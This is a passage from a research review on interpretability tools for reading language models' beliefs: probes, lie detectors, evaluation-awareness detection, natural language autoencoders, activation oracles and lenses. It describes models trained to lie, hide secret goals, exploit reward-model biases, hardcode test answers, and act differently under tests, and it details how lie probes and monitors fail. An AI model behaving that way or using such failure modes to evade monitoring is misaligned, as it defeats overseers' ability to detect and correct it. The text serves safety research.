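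The choice between a world model and a collection of rules is therefore partly a false one. The interventions show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, however messy the process that produces it. They don't show that the network would use the board for another task, and Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that it often wouldn't. The taxi results show that a network can track its location and still have an unreliable map, but not that it has no map at all. The Othello network trained on random games shows that training on sequences can produce a fairly coherent model.

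*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still describes the argument as central to research on language models. Newer evidence comes from networks that simulate video games. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* compared a transformer with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and found that nonlinear probes recovered the state of the game only slightly better than linear ones. Simple representations evidently occur beyond Othello and transformers. But these networks were trained to predict the game, so the result doesn't show how coherent a model an agent learns when it is trained only to act.

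Suppose a probe seems to show whether an agent believes that a server has a backup. An auditor could bring the agent to the same situation through two different sequences of commands that reveal the same facts. If the probe's outputs differ, it may be detecting the agent's history rather than its belief about the server. If they match, the auditor can edit the activations, check whether the agent becomes more or less likely to delete files, and then repeat the test on a task unlike those used in training.

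## Probing language models for facts and for their own situation

Researchers who probed Othello and Sokoban networks could list every fact they were looking for, but nobody can do this for a language-model agent that reads email, edits code and searches the web. The agent's task might depend on whether a customer has already paid, whether a file is the only copy, or whether the customer exists.

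An auditor could look for a general representation of truth, which would work for any sentence, or build a separate probe for each fact that matters. Researchers have tried both, and with both the probes have often picked up something that merely coincided with the belief in the training examples.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

An ordinary probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false, so it may learn what people think rather than what the model takes to be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

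CCS turns each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and records the model's activations for each. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then fits a linear probe, p, to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

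(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the confidence term, on the right, penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Here are four possible outputs for the question about cats:

| p("Yes" is true) | p("No" is true) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
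|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The last two outputs give opposite answers but have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test questions and reported the better score.

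Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. One test put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS scored 83.8% on the same model, slightly more than without the false examples. The model's activations evidently still carried the right answers when its output was wrong. But the false examples didn't mislead most of the models, so this evidence comes from a single model.

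### Other features that pass the same test

Truth is not the only feature that obeys the rule. Suppose a text asks whether cats are mammals and whether snakes are mammals, and mentions that Alice thinks both are. One probe tracks the truth and another tracks Alice's opinion:

| Probe | Cats: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Snakes: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
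| Alice's opinion | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any feature that divides the questions into two groups. If h is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of zero.

The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and gave the prompts to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. CCS had previously distinguished good reviews from bad ones, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to separate prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and did so perfectly.

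The next experiment is closer to what an auditor might face, since real datasets wouldn't contain those words. Each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from Alice about the review, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. In a further test, the prompts described Alice's general attitude without stating her opinion on each text. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted what Alice would think about the texts her attitude concerned. An agent reads many documents by people with their own views, so a CCS probe might indicate that a server is a disposable copy because an email's writer thought so.

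*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix for CCS and explains why CCS can fail. CCS removes the most prominent difference within each pair, the "Yes" or "No" ending, and in effect assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing the model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

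### Truth directions

If statements are labelled as true or false, researchers can at least rule out a probe that only detects an irrelevant word such as "Banana". In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used labelled statements to look for a *truth direction*, a direction in a model's activations that leads from false statements to true ones. The simplest way to estimate it is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Researchers can then shift a true statement's activations in the opposite direction and check whether the model starts to classify it as false.

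There may not be a single truth direction. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that Marks and Tegmark found the direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about the same subject, the locations of cities. This is consistent with the failure of earlier probes on negated sentences, which persisted even when Herrmann and Levinstein trained the probes on some other negated sentences. CCS was also unreliable when they rephrased sentences with negations.

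Part of the explanation may be that "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activations, so a probe can mistake negation for falsehood. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes a remedy from 2024 that uses two directions, one for truth and one for whether the sentence is negated. This addresses the confusion with negation, but not any confusions that nobody has noticed.

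### When a readout counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein respond by proposing four criteria for calling a representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects the model should know about. An auditor should start with easy questions, just as someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language would start with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. But on easy questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

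A probe's readout is coherent if it stays consistent across negations, rephrasings and combinations of statements. If an agent believes that a server has a backup and that the server is running, the same probe should show that the agent believes both together. Auditors can test coherence without knowing any of the answers. For instance, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent readout should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. Coherence is not enough on its own, as CCS shows.

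Uniformity means that one decoding method works across topics. It matters most for questions with no known answers, where nobody can check the probe directly. The different truth directions for positive and negative statements are weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this criterion as partly practical, since a better theory of where models store different beliefs could provide a method that works for all of them.

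Use means that the model relies on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose a model that wants to stay dry can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an auditor shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should choose the newspaper. This is harder to test than in Othello, where the edited board determines which moves are legal, because the right response to an edited belief depends on the model's goal. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would give different answers based on the same true belief.

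These criteria apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether the model's beliefs must also change sensibly over time. This gap is important for agents, because an agent that learns at step 10 that a backup has failed still needs to know it at step 40.

### Reading a description of the situation

A truth probe can only assess a sentence that somebody gives it. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to extract a set of facts from a model's activations. They used short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Given a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their probes had to produce the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

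They began with a separate probe for each category (names, countries, occupations and foods). Each probe checks the activations at every token (a word or part of a word) and reports which item in its category they represent, if any. Together, the probes identify "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist", but not who does which job.

Feng and colleagues built on an earlier discovery about how models link words. When a text says that Greg is a nurse, the activations for "nurse" contain one component for the word's meaning and another that ties it to "Greg". They found that 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture these ties. When they swapped two names' activations in only those dimensions, the model's answers about the two people also swapped, so the model uses these ties. The method therefore matches each occupation, country or food with the name it is most strongly tied to.

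The probes were trained on simple template sentences, then tested on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. The score is the number of correct statements extracted, divided by the number of distinct statements in the true and extracted sets combined. If there are six true statements and a method extracts five of them plus one false one, it scores 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
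|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The last three rows matter most. The instruction and the training changed the model's answers but left most of its representation of the text intact. In a third test, on gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still somewhat biased. Feng and colleagues infer that stereotypes distort both how the model represents the situation and how it answers questions about it.

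The method is still far from being able to read an agent's view of a company network. The researchers had to choose the categories in advance, and each contained only 14 to 60 values. Even so, the probes recovered all six facts from only 55% of the English stories, and the ties became harder to tell apart when a story had three people. The probes also show only how the model interpreted the text. An agent might correctly represent a notice that reads "this is a test server" without believing it.

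Agents also have to track changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about seven boxes whose contents change. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activations at the final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. An auditor who probes only that token may therefore miss facts that the model could still retrieve from elsewhere in the text. High accuracy can also be misleading, because with 100 possible objects and at most three in a box, a probe that always predicts "not present" is right at least 97% of the time.

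### Probing for evaluation awareness

An agent usually has to infer whether its environment is a test. To build a probe for this belief, researchers record activations while a model reads benchmark questions, labelled "evaluation", and requests from ordinary users, labelled "deployment".

Studies from 2025 made this look promising. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reviews several. One found that probes generalised to datasets they hadn't been trained on, and another reported that the signal grew steadily with model size, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could separate the two kinds of prompt at some layer of every model examined, and that a probe built from simple pairs of prompts worked on unfamiliar benchmarks. The models' outputs expressed only part of what the probe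 detected.

Benchmark questions look different from other prompts, however. Many offer four lettered options, while users write things like "help me fix this email". Devbunova separated the look of a prompt from its origin by having another model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions. The test also included lines from a dialogue benchmark, which read like ordinary conversation. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classed as evaluation:

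| Prompts | Origin | Usual training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Making the requests more formal without adding a benchmark's structure had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't responding to tone.

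Balanced training on all four kinds of prompt seems to solve the problem. But the probe's test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise those datasets. It also failed to class any of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as evaluation.

A deeper problem is that the labels record where a prompt came from, not what the model concluded about it. A model might reasonably think a multiple-choice question is part of a test, even if the question began as a real user's request. Some of the probe's 94.5% "errors" could therefore be accurate readings of a false belief. A probe could also sort every prompt correctly by how artificial it looks, even if the model draws no conclusion about the prompt.

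*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) comes closer to testing the belief. A *model organism* is a model that researchers set up to show a behaviour they want to study. The probes had to predict whether the model would produce a particular marker, so the labels came from the model's behaviour rather than the source of the prompt. The study reports AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

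The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks, and on two of them it was not clearly better than chance. Four directions derived from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these scored 0.931 on one benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have made it look very effective.

These results are compatible with the high scores in earlier work. Models clearly represent differences between benchmark prompts and ordinary ones, but a probe for those differences poorly predicts what a particular model will conclude about whether it is being tested. A probe's output of 0.6 also doesn't mean that the agent thinks there is a 60% chance it is in a test. To interpret an agent's good behaviour in a mock-up, an auditor needs something much closer to the agent's own estimate of that chance.

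Evaluation-awareness directions may still be useful for changing a model's behaviour. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple *steering* (adding a direction to the activations) worked better than more complex methods. Devbunova describes another experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during evaluations, then suppressed that behaviour by removing one direction.

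### Benchmarks for lie probes

In this research, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector can also be used to read beliefs. If an agent reports that a backup succeeded and the detector correctly signals a lie, the agent believes the backup failed.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known lie probe, training it on the activations of a model told to be honest or to deceive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in how the published code set that threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

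Even a probe that catches 73% of lies and wrongly flags about 1% of honest statements would be hard to use for constant monitoring. Suppose one statement in a thousand is a lie. Among 100,000 statements, the probe would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be right. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that such probes often wrongly flag fiction and role-play, which suggests that they respond partly to made-up content.

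Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contains several kinds of lie to test how well detectors generalise. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on other examples of lying and tested them on four parts of the benchmark, using the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1. The table gives the AUROC of the standard linear probe at two layers. The last column is for new probes trained on half of each set of lies and tested on the other half. These probes used activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

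| Lie | Earlier layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads the user about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to avoid helping with harm | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

The standard probe averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while probes trained on the same kind of lie averaged 0.93. Five other designs, including the one with two directions for truth and negation, averaged between 0.41 and 0.48.

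With scores of 0.13 and 0.14, the probe did separate these lies from the truthful answers, but it consistently rated the lies as more honest. Reversing its output would give a score of about 0.87, though an auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect can't know when to reverse it. The high scores in the last column don't prove that the model's belief can be read, because a probe trained on one kind of lie can learn the features of that situation instead.

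Training the whole model as a detector has the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. About a quarter of their labels changed when another model reviewed them, which shows how hard it is to be sure a wrong answer was a lie.

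### Did the model know it was lying?

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this uncertainty affects many earlier results. If researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green, it may come to believe the claim or may just repeat it as a reflex, and there is no lie to detect in either case. They examined seven existing families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

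They therefore made 13 model organisms whose *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before answering, stated the hidden belief. One model believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. The two versions trained to hide a user's gender relied on their hidden belief in 60% and 78% of new situations like this one. This is good evidence that they had learned more than a stock denial.

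Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest statements, so guessing scores 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored 0.85 on models instructed to lie and 0.52 on models trained to lie. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. It scored 0.85 on models given written instructions to keep the user's gender secret, so the training seems to have caused much of the drop.

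Some of the loss came from badly placed thresholds. The older probe's AUROC on the trained liars was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest statements, but at its chosen threshold it separated them barely better than chance. An auditor with known lies from the same model could choose a better threshold, but an auditor of a suspicious model lacks such examples.

A separate model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82. The comparison favours this model, because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the belief was visible in the chain of thought. Their verification method can't include cases where a model hides a belief and never writes it down.

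Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. This result covers only lies that the models were instructed to tell.

### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) argues against a view he once held, that examining a model's internals is the most reliable way to detect deception. Many researchers hold this view because a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear but would presumably find it harder to fake its internal computations. Nanda objects that this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

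Networks store many concepts in overlapping activations, and the tools for separating them introduce errors of their own. Showing that a model contains no deception is also much harder than finding an example of it. An auditor who understood 99% of a network could still have missed the part that mattered. Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence without a breakthrough, but allows that AI researchers might produce one.

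The lie-probe results support this conclusion for current methods. Cooney and colleagues find it plausible that detectors could be one useful tool among several, which is their weak hope. Their strong hope, which they consider far out of reach, is that detectors could justify confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal.

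Nanda also favours the more modest use, in which a probe adds a "source of de-correlated signal" that may catch what other methods miss. Suppose a monitor that reads an agent's text misses 20% of its lies and a probe misses 40%. If their failures are independent, both miss only 8%. If the probe misses every lie that the monitor misses, adding it catches no additional lies. Auditors therefore have to measure this overlap on the same set of lies and count the false alarms that the probe adds.

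One reader of Nanda's post gave a reason to expect some independence. Companies work hard to make a chatbot sound friendly and honest, which may make its words less trustworthy than those of the models in academic experiments while changing its activations less. Training against a readout can make the readout unreliable too. *Avoiding AI Deception* raises this risk for lie detectors.

Nanda has since become more enthusiastic about probes in particular, and told 80,000 Hours that they are a "really boring technique" that works. That is compatible with the earlier scepticism, because a probe that takes little compute to run can be worth having even if it only helps an auditor choose which transcripts to read first.

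## Translating activations into sentences

A decoder that turns activations into sentences can reveal a belief that auditors didn't think to look for. Training a probe requires choosing a fact first, which is a problem when an agent does something strange and nobody knows why. For example, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and few auditors would have thought to train a probe for "this user's first language is really Russian".

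In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied such a decoder to one of these conversations. The decoder's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the user mentioned vodka, the first obviously Russian detail. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

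### How a natural language autoencoder works

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of models that turns an activation into text and then rebuilds the activation from the text:

1. The auditor runs the target model on some text and records its activation, h, at one token. Most of the paper's NLAs read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The *verbaliser*, a retrained copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt with h inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a description, z, of four or five short passages.
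3. The *reconstructor*, which consists of the early layers of another copy, reads only z and produces an estimate, ĥ, of the original activation.

The training objective is to reduce the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the true activations from their descriptions. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover h more accurately. The error measure does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable.

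The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The paper's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

When the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both halves on notes by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these notes from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This training alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. But Opus 4.5 had seen only the text, so the verbaliser first learned to reproduce another model's guesses.

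### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The two halves could develop a private code, using odd phrases to carry information that a human reader would miss. In some early runs without the preliminary training, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

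A false statement can also help the reconstructor. One description of a text about Korean historical records wrongly claimed that the text named the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, but the claim still had the right country and subject. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction most on average, but losing a false claim on a related subject hurt more than losing an unrelated one.

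The score is also a poor measure of whether the verbaliser describes any single belief correctly. The agent's belief about whether a server is live or a copy may account for a tiny part of an activation, in which case training would hardly penalise a verbaliser for getting it wrong.

Decoders *confabulate*, producing false details that sound plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text. They report that false claims occurred at a "substantial rate" that stayed roughly flat throughout training. The descriptions got a text's theme right more often than names, and some included invented quotations. These checks cover only claims about the text, and nobody can check a claim about the model's beliefs in the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes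 the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, which is more than these results support.

### Detecting an unspoken suspicion

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle. In the paper's example, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

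Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had a grader read the corresponding descriptions. They counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if any description included a statement that the model was being tested. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it was being tested.

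The method also missed suspicions that the model stated openly. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model wrote that it was in a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention a test.

Like a probe's output, these percentages are not the model's own estimate of the chance that it is in a test. They also depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If each description independently had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test, the NLA would flag about 5% of transcripts, and a 0.5% chance would raise that to 22%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

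### Finding a planted objective

The same researchers tested whether NLAs help an automated auditor find a hidden motive. They used a model organism that Samuel Marks and colleagues designed in 2025. Its training data included a fictional Oxford paper on reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

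The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Different runs gave it different tools:

- Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA could find the root cause. Agents with a *sparse autoencoder*, an older tool that breaks an activation into a fixed set of learned features, did no better than agents without one.
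- With access to all the training data, an NLA raised the success rate further.
- With access to only the first stage of the training data, agents quickly found the fictional paper by searching for "reward model", and the NLA added nothing.

The NLA helped by connecting an odd habit, such as adding chocolate, to the idea of reward-model bias. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

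However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so the fictional paper had shaped its weights too. It might have detected the chocolate in the activation and drawn the explanation from those weights. That may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but the description would then be poor evidence that the model was using this knowledge when it wrote the recipe. NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation did affect the description.

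### Asking questions about an activation

An auditor with a suspicion may prefer a direct answer rather than a general description. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced *LatentQA*, the task of answering questions about a model's activations in ordinary language, and trained a language model to do it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended this to a much wider range of questions in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An *activation oracle* takes one or more activations and a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and writes an answer.

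The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, the researchers add the target's activation, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at that position:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Rescaling v to the length of h lets the oracle accept activations from different sources. Training uses about a million questions with known answers. Some are about instructions the target model received, some are yes-no questions about a text, and others require the oracle to give the words just before or after the activation.

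Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models each hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. Methods that used only prompts did at least as well as the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

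The secret-word test is convincing in one respect, because the researchers built each oracle from the original model, before anyone had taught it a secret, so the secret was not stored in the oracle's own weights. But the oracles were still wrong about four times in five, and a real auditor would not have the correct answer to check against.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering decoders, simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10%. One decoder, asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They trained on a single, narrow set of questions, so a better-trained decoder might be more reliable. An auditor should still prefer "What kind of machine is this?" to "Does the agent think this machine is a copy?"

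### Lenses that produce words

A *lens* turns an activation into a ranked list of words without using a second language model. The oldest, the *logit lens*, takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the matrix that the model uses at the end to score possible next words. It works poorly in earlier layers, where the network represents information in a different format from the final layer.

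Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when someone slightly changes each input number. For each layer ℓ, they measured how small changes to the activation at position t affect the final layer at that position and later ones, t′, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

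J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Applying J, the model's usual rescaling, and then W to an activation gives each word a score. The top words are those the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the result as an average over the outputs the model anticipates, and stresses that it is approximate.

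In one demonstration, a model had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, although 21 and 42 appear in neither the question nor the answer. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered more of those steps than the logit lens or the *tuned lens*, which researchers train to predict the model's final output.

The J-lens is bad at predicting the next word, and Gurnee and colleagues rank it last of the three on that measure. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse at recovering the model's top next word at every layer tested, which agrees with the original result. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher commissioned by Anthropic accepts the main claims and expects the lens to be useful but limited, for example in generating hypotheses about strange behaviour.

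For an auditor of beliefs, the biggest limitation is that a list of words doesn't show how the words are related. Gurnee and colleagues found "fake" near the top of the list when a model was reading the contrived blackmail scenario, when it was reading search results that an auditor had fabricated, and when it was inventing a software bug itself. So the word could mean that the agent doubts its whole environment, distrusts one document, or is about to lie.

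The J-lens can also name only words that are a single token for the model, so it shows "black" where the relevant idea is "blackmail". The *template lens* (T-lens), from the same paper, gets round this. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers recorded the target model's average activation at the end of those passages, μ(w), and computed

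t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

Here μ is the average over all the passages, Σ describes how the activations vary together, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. An activation that points in the direction t(w) resembles those that occur when the model is about to output w. This lens returns "blackmail" in the blackmail scenario, but it sometimes jumps ahead to the final answer, and a few words appear near the top of many lists for no clear reason. *Template lens*, an independent version for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, reports reproducing the comparison with the J-lens on a 12-word pilot.

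A third variant, the *oracle lens*, produces short phrases. When the model read the timestamp on an email announcing that it would be wiped, one phrase the lens produced was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". As in an NLA, one model proposes text and another converts it back into numbers, but the second model is fixed before the first starts learning from it. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this leaves less room for confabulation. The lens explains only 31% of the variation in the activations, on a somewhat different measure from the one used for NLAs.

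### What internal tools add to ordinary questioning

These are all *white-box* tools, which read or change a model's internals, whereas *black-box* tools use only its inputs and outputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator agent questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

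With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, another model wrote many varied prompts, such as ones that made the target continue a raw piece of text or write the user's next message.

The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The table gives the average change for five of these tools, including activation oracles, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders.

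| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change from ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | By imitating evasive replies | +6.7 points |
| From example conversations | By imitating evasive replies | About zero |
| From documents describing it | With penalties for confessing | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | With penalties for confessing | −3.8 points |

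On the easiest targets, in the first row, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools. On the easiest version of a model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with them, compared with one run without them. It found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

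An investigator may fail to use the right evidence even when a tool reveals it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. Sparse autoencoders picked out features related to programming problems, but the investigating agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Noisy tools also drew agents away from lines of questioning that would have worked.

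AuditBench is an imperfect guide to belief audits. It tests for hidden habits, and its decoders read activations from 50 generic prompts, whereas someone investigating what an agent believed usually has a transcript and knows which moments matter. The benchmark also did not include NLAs or the J-lens. Still, it gives auditors a good reason to compare any new decoder with well-designed questioning before relying on it.

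### Is the decoder reading the activation or guessing from the text?

Suppose an agent is working on a server called "test-01", and a decoder reports that the agent thinks it is in a test. The activation probably encodes the server's name, and the decoder could infer a test from that name whether or not the agent did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a decoder could make such inferences, but think it has less room to do so than a model that reads the whole transcript, because it sees only one activation.

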